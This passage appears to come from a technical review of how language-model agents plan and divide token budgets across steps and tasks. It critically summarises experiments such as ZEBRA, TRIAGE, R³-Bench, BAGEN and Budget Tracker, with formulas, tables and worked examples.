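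A shared error does more damage than the smooth curves suggest. If the controller doubles its token estimates for every step, the solver divides the budget as if it were half as large. In the trophy problem, this would cut refinement's share from 72% to 56%, or from 1.3 cents to about 1.0. The curves predict only a small loss of quality, but the smaller amount might no longer cover a complete rewrite.

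### Fixed shares from past runs

Someone who has already run the system can divide the budget without any estimates. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen measured each stage's share of spending when there was no limit, then used those shares for every task. Planning got 9.0%, breaking down the plan 5.4%, writing code 14.8% and refinement 70.8%. At the tight budget this scored 0.529, well above direct allocation and about the same as the additive solver's 0.526. The multiplicative solver scored higher, at 0.540, but the difference was only just significant.

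Hamri and Talgam-Cohen call fixed shares the strongest baseline they tested. They point out that the shares come from past runs and need measuring again for each new system, while ZEBRA works from the first task. That matters for a new or unusual job, but in their experiments the past runs were already available, because the researchers had run every task 30 times to set its budget. A company that uses the same agents every day would have similar records, so ZEBRA's advantage over fixed shares would be small at best.

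### Paying for the estimates

The main results don't count the controller's cost against the budget. ZEBRA's estimates cost about 0.36 cents per task, and direct allocation's reply cost 0.23 cents. At the tight budget, estimation made up about 29% of ZEBRA's total spending. The average budget was 1.22 cents, but ZEBRA with the additive solver spent an average of 1.34 cents when the cost of estimation was included.

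Hamri and Talgam-Cohen repeated some of the tests after deducting the controller's cost from the budget for both methods. On the programming tasks at the 80% budget, the multiplicative solver scored significantly higher than direct allocation (0.544 versus 0.530). They did not report this test at the tight budget, where estimation would have used about a third of the budget. On HotpotQA, both solver variants still led by about 0.05 at the 80% budget. At the 50% budget, their leads shrank to 0.003 and 0.014, and neither was significant.

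The researchers accept this as a limit of the method and recommend it only when the budget is large compared with the cost of the estimates. The same accounting question arises outside language models. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) studied how to divide computation among route-planning problems solved by neural networks, and found that the gain fell to about a third when the trial runs that guided the division were counted as part of the computation. A controller's reply costing a fraction of a cent would hardly matter in longer work by agents. But no ZEBRA experiment had a budget of more than a few cents, so it is unknown how well the estimates would work on a job costing several dollars.

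As evidence that the estimates are worth making, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compare ZEBRA at the 50% budget with an equal split at the 80% budget. The equal split scored 0.499, lower than either solver variant. This is an easy test for ZEBRA to pass, because an equal split gives the steps that need few tokens far more than they can use. On the trophy problem, it left half its budget unused.

Direct allocation had the higher score per dollar spent in three of four comparisons: against both solver variants at the 80% budget and against the additive solver at the 50% budget. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen reply that this is the wrong measure for someone who has already committed the money, because unspent funds have no value to that user. They add that because returns diminish, a method that spends less will usually have a better ratio even if its result is worse. They compare direct allocation to a student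 who has 20 hours to prepare for an exam, studies for 10 and scores 80, while another studies for 18 and scores 100.

The reply is fair for a fixed budget that nobody can spend on anything else, but it does not apply to a company that pays per token and could spend the savings on other tasks.

ZEBRA's one win on score per dollar also appears to rest on an inconsistent figure. The main results list an average cost of 1.10 cents for the multiplicative solver at the tight budget, but the breakdown by step lists 0.97 cents before estimation and 0.36 cents for the estimates, or about 1.33 cents in total. At that cost, the solver's score per dollar is about 41, below direct allocation's 46, so direct allocation wins all four comparisons. The two methods also scored about the same when they actually spent similar amounts. Direct allocation at the 80% budget cost 1.40 cents and scored 0.539, almost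 the same cost and score as the multiplicative solver at the 50% budget.

### Which tasks the experiments left out

The experiments covered only tasks with fairly predictable costs. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen started with 441 programming problems and dropped about half, mainly because their cost varied too much between identical runs. They kept a task only if the standard deviation of its cost was below 35% of the average. On HotpotQA they kept 114 of 400 questions, after also removing those that the model almost always or almost never answered correctly.

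This was reasonable because a budget of half the normal compute means little if the normal amount is unstable. Both methods also faced the same tasks, so this did not obviously favor either. But the selection left out the work that is hardest to budget for. When a step's compute use varies widely from run to run, a fixed limit will often be too low or too high, however well the controller estimates the average. None of the results show whether ZEBRA would keep its lead on such steps.

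GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote and refined all of the code, even in the tests with newer controllers, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Models that write out long hidden reasoning would use tokens very differently in each step. The method's developers produced all of these results themselves, on short tasks with three or four fixed steps.

### Other ways to divide a budget between steps

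Another approach is to try several divisions and measure the results. In *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed which model to use for each step and how many answers to sample from it. The system ran these proposals, and the language model used the scores to write guidelines and suggest better divisions. This replaces estimated curves with observed results, but it requires trial runs on similar tasks, and in software development a single trial can take hours.

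Experiments by Wang and colleagues also cast doubt on ZEBRA's assumption that the tokens one step needs do not depend on how well another step went. On questions that required looking up documents, they varied the quality of the search and measured how many sampled answers the next step needed. With good search results, a model with 8 billion parameters did best with 10 samples. With mediocre results it needed 20, and with poor results it was still improving at 90. The budget for search therefore affects the best budget for answering. Even ZEBRA's multiplicative solver does not account for this, because it uses a separate, fixed curve for each step.

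A simpler method is to ask for difficulty ratings and divide the tokens in proportion. Lin and colleagues had a small model break each question into parts and rate their difficulty, then compared splitting tokens by rating with splitting them equally. On varied written instructions, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters scored 41.0 with equal shares and 41.3 with weighted ones, using about 650 tokens either way. The difference is well within random variation, so the ratings contributed little there. On mathematics and travel planning, the most efficient schedules generally combined the ratings with a fixed weighting toward the early parts.

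## Planning a set of tasks under one token budget

When a budget covers several separate tasks, the planner can also skip some. In TRIAGE, the test modeled on a timed exam, models on average did only slightly better than chance at choosing tasks, and they usually assigned too few tokens to finish the work.

### How TRIAGE works

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta first had each model attempt every problem once with no budget, and recorded whether the answer was right and how many output tokens it took. The problems came from AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). They divided each set into pools of 30 problems.

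The budget for a pool was a fraction of the tokens that the same model had used on it. At half budget, a model that had used 300,000 tokens got 150,000. A fresh session of the model then planned how to spend the budget, given the problems and the budget but not the recorded results or token counts. Every problem was worth one point. The planner had to return an ordered list of problems to attempt, with a token amount for each and a total within the budget.

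The researchers scored each plan in two ways against the recorded runs. With advisory amounts, the selected problems are taken in the planned order, and each uses as many tokens as it did in its recorded run. The plan stops at the first problem that needs more than the remaining budget, even if a later one would still fit. With enforced amounts, the plan gets a point for a problem only if the recorded answer was right and used no more tokens than the plan gave it. The full amount counts as spent either way, so tokens left over from a short answer can't be used for a longer one.

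Efficiency places the plan's points on a scale between chance and perfect knowledge:

efficiency = (V_plan − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

V_plan is the number of points the plan earns, V_random is the average for 1,000 random orders, and V_best is what a planner that knew every task's result and token use would earn. A score of 0 matches random order, 1 matches perfect knowledge, and a negative score is worse than random.

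Here is an invented pool of four problems with a half budget of 6,000 tokens:

| Problem | Recorded tokens | Solved | Planned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | yes | 1,500 |
| B | 2,000 | yes | 1,500 |
| C | 3,000 | no | left out |
| D | 6,000 | yes | 3,000 |

The best plan solves A and B, for 2 points. In a random order, A and B each earn a point if they come before D, which happens half the time. D earns a point only if it comes first, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 1.25 points. Suppose the model plans B, then A, then D. If the token amounts are advisory, B and A use 3,000 tokens and D no longer fits, so the plan earns 2 points and its efficiency is 1. If the amounts are enforced, only A finishes, and the efficiency is (1 − 1.25) / (2 − 1.25), or −0.33. If the plan had given A 900 tokens, it would have earned no points under enforcement, and its efficiency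 would have been −1.67.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also compare enforced plans with random orders, which have no limits on individual problems. A negative enforced score therefore doesn't mean that random token amounts would have done better.

### Results at half budget

The experiment tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and GLM 5.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. At half budget, the average efficiency was 0.10 when the token amounts were advisory and −0.60 when they were enforced.

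| Problem set | Average efficiency, advisory | Average efficiency, enforced |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.06 | −0.77 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.11 | −0.64 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.35 | −0.19 |

The last row is too favorable. When a model solved no task in a pool, every plan for that pool scores 1, because no plan could have earned more. Models solved 1% to 8% of Humanity's Last Exam, and at a 1% success rate about three-quarters of the pools would contain no task the model solved. Without Humanity's Last Exam, the advisory average is 0.01, which is no better than random order.

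On the other three sets, only 5 of 89 enforced scores were above zero. Many were close to −0.95. A plan that earns no points gets that score when random order earns about half of the best possible total.

Individual models' scores varied widely around these averages. GLM 5.1 without extended reasoning was good at choosing and ordering problems, with advisory scores of 0.76 on AIME, 0.68 on GPQA Diamond and 0.88 on LiveCodeBench, but its enforced scores on the same sets were −0.71, −0.82 and −0.62. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning stayed above zero on all four sets under enforcement, with scores from 0.07 to 0.36. Skill in one subject often did not carry over to another. DeepSeek V3 with extended reasoning, for example, had an advisory score of 0.69 on AIME and −0.69 on LiveCodeBench. Larger models were not consistently better. Scores rose with size among three Qwen 3.5 models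 with 4 to 27 billion parameters, but not in the older Qwen 2.5 family.

Extended reasoning helped models solve problems more than it helped them plan. Ten models ran with and without it on all four sets, giving 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 28 of them, with Gemini 2.5 Flash going from 28% to 62% on AIME. The advisory score rose in 20 and fell in 19, while the enforced score fell in 32. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, and the models did not budget for enough of the increase.

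### Which part of the plan failed

The models gave about 80% of the problems they selected fewer tokens than the recorded run had used, typically a quarter as many. To measure how much this mattered, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but replaced the token amounts. Dividing the budget equally among the selected problems closed 57% of the gap between the enforced and advisory results, and giving each problem 20% more tokens than its recorded run had used closed 89%.

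Dividing the budget by the models' own estimates therefore worked worse than dividing it equally. An equal split does fairly well because a few very long answers raise the average token use, so an average share is enough for many of the shorter ones. Models also often need few tokens for the problems they can solve.

Enforced plans failed even when the pool contained only problems that the model had already solved, so poor judgment of what is solvable can't be the main cause of these failures. Overconfidence about single tasks, which an earlier section described, could still ruin a plan by filling it with problems the model can't solve.

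### Forecasts or shares of a budget

These results suggest that the models badly underestimated how many tokens they would use. But this is hard to establish because the prompt makes each number both a forecast and a share of a fixed total.

At half budget, the models selected about 69% of the problems. If those problems had average token needs, they required 69% of the pool's total tokens, but the budget covered only 50%. Even a planner with exact token counts for every problem could then have given the selected problems only 72% of what they needed. If it had spread the shortage evenly, it would have solved none of them under enforcement. A model that drops few problems therefore has to allocate too few tokens, regardless of its estimates of what the problems need.

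The pools of solved problems fit this explanation closely. Every problem in them is worth attempting, so a model has a reason to keep them all. The median ratio of token amount to recorded token use in these pools was 0.48, close to the 0.50 that a perfect forecaster would have had if it kept every problem and divided half the budget in proportion to token use.

However, in the ordinary pools, the rule about the total explains only amounts that are too low by a factor of about 1.4, and the amounts were typically too low by a factor of four. For amounts to be that low, the models must have given some other problems much more than they needed or left part of the budget unassigned.

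The results at full budget are stronger evidence that the models misjudged costs. This budget equals the recorded cost of all 30 problems, so the planner has no need to understate costs. When the token amounts are advisory, a plan that lists every problem in any order earns every attainable point. The models still missed 29% of those points on average, because they left out problems they had solved. When the amounts were enforced, they missed 82%.

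A full budget leaves no spare tokens, and token use varied by about 13% across repeated runs of the same problem, so even a good forecaster would lose some points. But a planner given the average token use for each problem could drop a sixth of the work and allot each remaining problem 20% more than its average. If token use follows a bell curve, about 94% of those problems would finish within their limits. The planner would miss about 22% of the points if it dropped problems at random, and fewer if it dropped the ones it couldn't solve.

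Random variation is therefore much too small to explain a loss of 82%. The models assigned too little even when they were free to assign enough, but the half-budget scores make their expectations look more wrong than they were. An experiment would separate the two effects by asking the models for their forecasts before revealing the budget, then using an ordinary algorithm to choose the problems.

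### Unanswerable questions

Leaving out unanswerable problems should be the easiest way to save tokens. To test whether models do this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced between a quarter and all of the problems in science and mathematics pools with unanswerable ones, then counted how many of these each of four models left out of its plan.

| Model | Left out, science, a quarter unanswerable | Left out, mathematics, a quarter unanswerable | Left out when every problem was unanswerable |
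|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67% | 88% | 40% in both subjects |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 54% | under 8% in both |

Gemini 2.5 Flash left out between 60% and 79% in every test. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, left out at most 30% in science and 13% in mathematics. When every problem was unanswerable, the right plan was to attempt none, but GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B planned to attempt nearly all of them.

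The researchers suggest that training a model to reason may make it worse at recognizing hopeless problems. The comparison between the two Qwen models is only weak evidence for this, because they come from different generations and differ in more than their reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers say also had reasoning training, did best.

The measure is also flawed because a planner that leaves out half of every pool for any reason will leave out about half of the unanswerable problems. Gemini's steady rate could mean that it recognizes unanswerable problems or that it tends to write short plans. Comparing that rate with the share of answerable problems Gemini left out would show which.

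The prompt did not warn the planner that some problems might be impossible. Two other prompts did, in a separate test on ordinary and expert problems. At three-quarters of the full budget, they raised the advisory score of Qwen 3.5 27B with extended reasoning from 0.29 to 0.42 with one prompt and 0.48 with the other. For Kimi K2.5 with extended reasoning, one prompt raised the score slightly and the other lowered it.

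### Fresh answers instead of recorded ones

TRIAGE scores plans against recorded answers, which takes little compute and treats every plan alike. However, it assumes that the model would write exactly what it wrote when it had no limit. The model therefore has no chance to adapt its answers to the budget, as a person does by writing less when given ten minutes for an exam question instead of an hour.

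In a follow-up experiment, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta therefore had three models solve the problems again without extended reasoning. They told each model in the prompt that the token amount from its own full-budget plan was a strict limit, but did not cut off answers that exceeded it.

| Model | Accuracy, recorded run | Accuracy, told its own limit | Answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 16.2% | 36.6% |
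| Kimi K2.5 | 8.4% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.8% | 17.1% | 16.0% |

Most answers exceeded their token limits, so the use of recorded answers only partly explains the poor enforced scores. About two-thirds of the problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered accuracy and, for Gemini and GLM 5.1, the share of answers within the limit. On the other three sets, Gemini kept 58% to 64% of its answers within its limits, while Kimi kept only 4% to 15%.

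Accuracy rose for all three models even though they mostly ignored the stated limit. The researchers conclude that the limit worked as a request to be brief. The effect was largest for GLM 5.1 on AIME, where accuracy went from 10% to 61%, so the model could solve most of the AIME problems that TRIAGE had recorded as unsolvable for it. The recorded answers come from one attempt with one prompt, so the "best possible" plan calculated from them can be well short of what the model could achieve.

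In another small trial on six pools, the same three models could revise their plans as results came in. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 earned more points than with a fixed plan, but Gemini's average fell from 7.5 to 6.0. Replanning used 3.0 times as many tokens as solving on average, and the researchers did not count those tokens against the budget. The text Kimi wrote while replanning was about twice the entire solving budget. The revised plans also used fresh answers while the fixed plans used recorded ones, so the trial can't show how much the revisions themselves helped. In three of the six pools, the fresh runs earned more points than the supposed maximum.

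### Contests with live answers

Newer models do better when they solve the problems during the test and can adjust their plans as they work. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six models contests of six problems each in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used on such contests when it had no limit. In one version, the model wrote a single response with a cap on its output tokens. In the other, it had tools and a limited number of actions, such as running a program, and could see how many remained. The model never had to state how much of the budget it would use on each problem.

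To find the best division of tokens, the researchers also ran each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. They used the success rates to calculate which problems to attempt and how many tokens to give each one. The table shows the average number of problems solved out of six, across the three subjects, for two of the models.

| Version and budget | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, best division | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, best division |
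|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, 20% | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 3.10 |
| No tools, 80% | 2.23 | 2.89 | 3.13 | 4.20 |
| Tools, 20% | 2.45 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 3.97 |
| Tools, 80% | 4.64 | 5.36 | 4.83 | 5.15 |

With tools and the larger budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 94% as many problems as the best division of the budget. That is far better than the enforced results in TRIAGE, although a count of actions is much easier to follow than a count of tokens not yet written. GPT-5.5's lowest score comes from an extreme case, because it normally writes so little without tools that its 20% budget for six mathematics problems was only about 230 tokens.

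The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table. The calculation picks the budget level with the highest measured success rate, and each rate comes from only five runs, so luck inflates the highest one. If a problem has a true success rate of 50% at two budget levels, the higher of the two measured rates will average about 62%.

The researchers also compared the contests with an equal split of the larger budget, without tools. The equal split beat four of the six models according to their main text, but three according to their abstract. This comparison favors the equal split, which gets credit for a problem if any of its 25 separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

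Although the problems were in random order, their order clearly affected spending. Without tools, all six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output that the researchers could attribute to a specific problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

Models with tools missed some problems that the best division of the budget would have solved. At the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 had spent its actions on other problems in 66% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 59%. At the 80% budget, GPT-5.5's most common failure, in 55% of such cases, was to stop after making partial progress.

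A simple rule partly fixed this in programming. The agent had to try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. At the 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, and two weaker models also improved. In mathematics, the rule lowered the scores of two of the three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiling and testing a quick attempt at a program show whether more work will help, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem reveals little.

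Attempting many problems also worked well in an earlier set of contests. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 twelve programming problems and one budget of credits to spend on tokens, hints and tests. A program that failed any test earned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried many problems and ranked first in all four contests. GPT-5-Codex submitted only answers it was confident about and ranked second. In the hardest contest, it scored 3.0 points and Gemini scored 14.6. But in some runs GPT-5-Codex scored as high as 29, while a typical run by a leading model scored about 15.

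Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable model did worse because it was too cautious. But caution could do little good under their rules, because penalties for wrong answers only broke ties and did not reduce the budget. Choosing tasks carefully would help more if failed attempts carried heavier penalties.

### Hard limits and smooth curves

TRIAGE's enforced rule and ZEBRA's quality curves rest on opposite assumptions about unfinished work. On the curves that Hamri and Talgam-Cohen use, giving a step slightly too few tokens lowers its quality only slightly, which is why doubling the true token needs in the earlier two-step example reduced the attainable quality by only about 3%.

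Under an enforced limit, giving 1,900 tokens to a problem that needs 2,000 wastes all 1,900 and earns nothing, while giving it 2,100 earns the full point and wastes only 100. Errors are especially harmful when they all go in the same direction. A plan that gives every problem 5% less than it needs earns no points, even if it ranks the problems perfectly and divides the budget in the right proportions.

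Random variation in a task's token use makes the cutoff at the token limit slightly less sharp. If token use varies by 13% around its average, the task's chance of finishing rises from 10% to 90% as the limit goes from 83% to 117% of that average, a 1.4-fold increase. ZEBRA's curve rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling over a 22-fold increase in tokens.

The curve that Wan and colleagues use also has a threshold. If a task produces nothing below 1,000 tokens and peaks at 2,000, their rule gives it either nothing or at least 1,618 tokens, because any smaller amount returns less per token. At 1,618 tokens, the task reaches about 91% of its peak. So as the budget shrinks, the planner should drop whole tasks instead of trimming all of them. Wan and colleagues report up to three times the accuracy of a uniform limit when tokens are scarce, using a trained predictor, a method covered in a later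 section.

The right safety margin depends on how accurate the forecasts are. The next table assumes a budget that would cover ten solvable tasks at their forecast token use, with plenty of similar tasks waiting. It also assumes that actual token use follows a bell curve around the forecast and that unused tokens are lost, as in TRIAGE.

| Tokens reserved per task | Tasks finished if costs vary by 13% | Tasks finished if costs vary by 50% |
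|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Forecast plus 10% | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Forecast plus 20% | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Forecast plus 40% | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Twice the forecast | 5.0 | 4.9 |

If the only error is the 13% variation between runs, a margin of about 20% is best. The same margin worked well in the TRIAGE test with true token counts. If errors are 50%, which is closer to GPT-5.4's error on software repairs, no margin helps much.

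Most of this loss disappears if each task's unused tokens go back into the budget before the next task starts. With token use that varies by 13% and a margin of 20%, the agent would finish about 9.4 tasks instead of 7.8. With errors of 50%, it would finish about 9.8 if it reserved twice the forecast, because a generous limit wastes almost no tokens when most tasks don't use all of it. An agent that launches all its tasks at once can't recover tokens this way, so it depends much more on accurate forecasts.

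## Revising the estimate while the work runs

Once work has begun, a planner can see how many tokens the agent has used, what it has found and how much of the budget remains. It could use this information to correct a poor first estimate or stop a hopeless run.

Ordinary software can track what an agent has spent without any forecasting. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a program that does this. Before each call to the model, the program counts the input tokens and reserves the most that the response could cost. When the response arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the unused reserve to the budget. It stops the run before any call that the budget can't cover. But this accounting doesn't show whether the remaining money is enough to finish the task, which depends on the work still to be done.

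The decision to continue also depends only on the remaining cost and the expected value of finishing, because the agent can't recover tokens it has already used. Suppose a finished task is worth $1, the run has already cost 90 cents, and finishing would cost another 30 cents. With a 50% chance of success, continuing gains 20 cents on average, even though the full run will lose money whether or not it succeeds. With a 20% chance, continuing loses 10 cents on average, so the agent should stop.

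### Questioning a model about its own run

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can forecast the resources they need to finish a run. They recorded a model's full attempt at a task without enforcing a budget. They then showed the same model the record up to each turn, along with the resources used so far and a budget for the whole task. The model had to give an interval for what it still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget. Because the prompt supplied the running count, the test measured forecasting without requiring the model to track its past use. The token counts also excluded the rereading of earlier conversation, which is what made token use so difficult to forecast before a run.

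The tests used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that require looking up several facts, with a budget of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, repairs to real software, with token budgets based on the median for each model's runs
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor with limits on money, time and storage space

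In Sokoban, an estimate might need to change partway through a run because the player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In Warehouse, the researchers paired each finished run with a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half of the runs had met them.

The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B, all with little or no hidden reasoning. Each made 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where each made 64.

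### The trade between coverage and width

If a run succeeded and the interval contained the number of tokens it still needed, the score was

1 − (upper end − lower end) / tokens still needed

or zero if this was negative. An interval that missed the number scored zero, and so did calling a successful run impossible.

Suppose that at some point a run is equally likely to need another 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 or 2,000 tokens. The table compares four intervals for this example.

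| Interval | Chance of containing the true number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 800 to 1,200 | 60% | 0.35 |
| 600 to 1,200 | 80% | 0.23 |
| 600 to 2,000 | 100% | 0.06 |

The interval from 800 to 1,200 scores best. If the true number is 1,000, it scores 1 − 400/1,000, or 0.6. The widest interval is never wrong, but it would not help a planner with 1,500 tokens left decide whether the run will fit. The best-scoring interval could mislead that planner, because it suggests the run will fit even though there is a 20% chance it won't. The planner needs to know the chance of exceeding 1,500 tokens, which neither interval gives.

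The hit rates below show how often the intervals contained the true number in successful runs. They have no exact target because the prompt asked for the tightest interval that would still contain the true number, without setting a confidence level such as 90%.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
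| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The best hit rate was about one in two, and no model led in more than one environment. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at forecasting. For example, Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet gave better intervals. The published average scores are less reliable than the hit rates. Under the formula, an average score can't exceed the hit rate, yet Gemini's average score on Sokoban is 0.313 and its hit rate is only 8.8%.

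For every model in every environment, the intervals that missed were more often too low than too high. Coding agents also tended to underestimate before starting, so seeing part of the work did not remove that tendency. Within an environment, weaker models generally gave more optimistic estimates.

### Whether later estimates are better

Lin, Wang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted which runs would succeed within the budget. They calculated an F1 score for the "possible" predictions and another for the "impossible" ones, then averaged the two. The F1 score combines the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of relevant cases it found.

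The score across all turns was higher than the first-turn score in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. Gemini improved from 40.0% to 61.9% on Sokoban, but Qwen3-235B fell from 47.6% to 35.1% on SWE-bench. The comparison is imperfect because long runs contribute more of the later answers.

The improvement was clearest in Warehouse. Half of the cases there were achievable, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. Both Claude models scored exactly that on the first turn. Over all turns, the five models scored between 61% and 67%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

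A planner could also project the remaining resource use from the average use per turn so far. In Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed, the models usually predicted storage use better than this projection, especially early in a run. For money, the projection was often as accurate as the models. The projection is harder to apply to a software repair, because nobody knows how many turns remain.

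Models were slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still classified the task as possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping when the model says "impossible"

Lin, Wang and colleagues calculated what would happen if a system ended each run the first time the model called it impossible. The table shows the share of tokens this would save on failed runs.

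| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |

Much of the overall savings came from Warehouse, where the models often called a case impossible early. Many of those cases had targets or limits far from what the run achieved, which may have made them easier to reject. Search-R1 runs usually lasted only two to four turns, so there was little to save.

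Lin, Wang and colleagues report that stopping early would lower the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Most of that loss comes from Warehouse, where GPT-5.2 wrongly output "impossible" 176 times. It gave ten answers per run, so the errors must be spread over at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets. Stopping whenever it output "impossible" would therefore have ended more than a quarter of the successful Warehouse runs.

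The published rate of false calls hides this because its total includes answers from failed runs, although the paper describes the rate as a share of the answers given during successful runs. The paper lists GPT-5.2's rate in Warehouse as 13.8%, but the rate is about 27% when only successful runs are counted.

The results for software repair are more encouraging. The five models together would have stopped 44 of 125 failed runs and no successful ones. The researchers questioned the models at only a sample of the turns in these long runs, so asking at every turn could catch more failures but also stop some successful runs.

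None of the savings figures account for the tokens used to question the model, and each question makes it reread the conversation. In the small TRIAGE trial, replanning used more tokens than solving the problems. A system could reduce this overhead by asking only at a few checkpoints. The researchers also did not compare the models' judgments with a simple rule, such as ending every run after a fixed number of tokens.

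### Training a model to make the estimates

The same study trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to make these estimates on an easier version of Sokoban. Half of the test cases were achievable, so always giving the same answer would have been right 50% of the time. Training on 794 examples with the correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%.

Lin, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn the answer format. The examples could also have taught it which situations in this puzzle lead to failure. Three models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, which fits the second explanation.

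Intervals improved less, and the result depended on the width of the intervals in the training examples. The next table gives the intervals' coverage and the median error of their midpoints, with the error measured as a share of the tokens still needed. The last row adds reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from their scores.

| Training intervals | Coverage | Median midpoint error |
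|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| True number ± 10% | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| True number ± 100 tokens | 46.8% | 49.1% |
| True number ± 500 tokens | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| True number ± 1,000 tokens | 89.5% | 169.5% |
| True number ± 30%, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 28.2% |

Wider intervals in the table easily exceed the 47% that the paper describes as a ceiling on coverage, but they are much less useful when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. The scoring rule also discourages high coverage, as in the invented example above. The intervals from the model with the highest score after reinforcement learning contained the true number only 27.9% of the time.

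Reinforcement learning failed without the training examples. In two of three such attempts, the model learned to call everything impossible, and in the third it gave single numbers instead of intervals. The full procedure worked better on some other tasks, with coverage of 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for costs in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, coverage was zero, and almost half the answers were in the wrong format.

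### Showing agents their remaining budget

Developers can show an agent how much of its budget remains and let it adapt, instead of asking it for a forecast. Anthropic's token countdown does this so that the model can pace itself and report its findings before the budget runs out. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar display called Budget Tracker, which counts tool calls, such as web searches, instead of tokens. They chose tool calls partly because it is often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for long tasks.

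After each tool call, Budget Tracker shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain. The prompt also includes advice for each level of remaining budget. A search agent with at least 70% of its budget left should try three to five different queries at once, and one with less than 30% should make a single focused query.

| Task and model | Limit on calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost without, cents | Cost with, cents |
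|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.89 | 3.04 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.50 | 18.88 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.59 | 23.31 |

With the same limit, agents with the tracker succeeded more often but cost slightly to moderately more. The paper's headline saving of 31% comes from comparing two web research agents that were about equally accurate, one with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, and the other with no tracker and a limit of 100.

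The tracker helped most in software repair with a 50-call limit, although it barely changed the number of calls used. Without the tracker, allowing ten more calls raised success from 36.8% to 53.2%, probably because many runs had been close to finishing when they reached the limit. An agent that can tell it is near the limit can submit its work in time, without forecasting how many tokens it needs.

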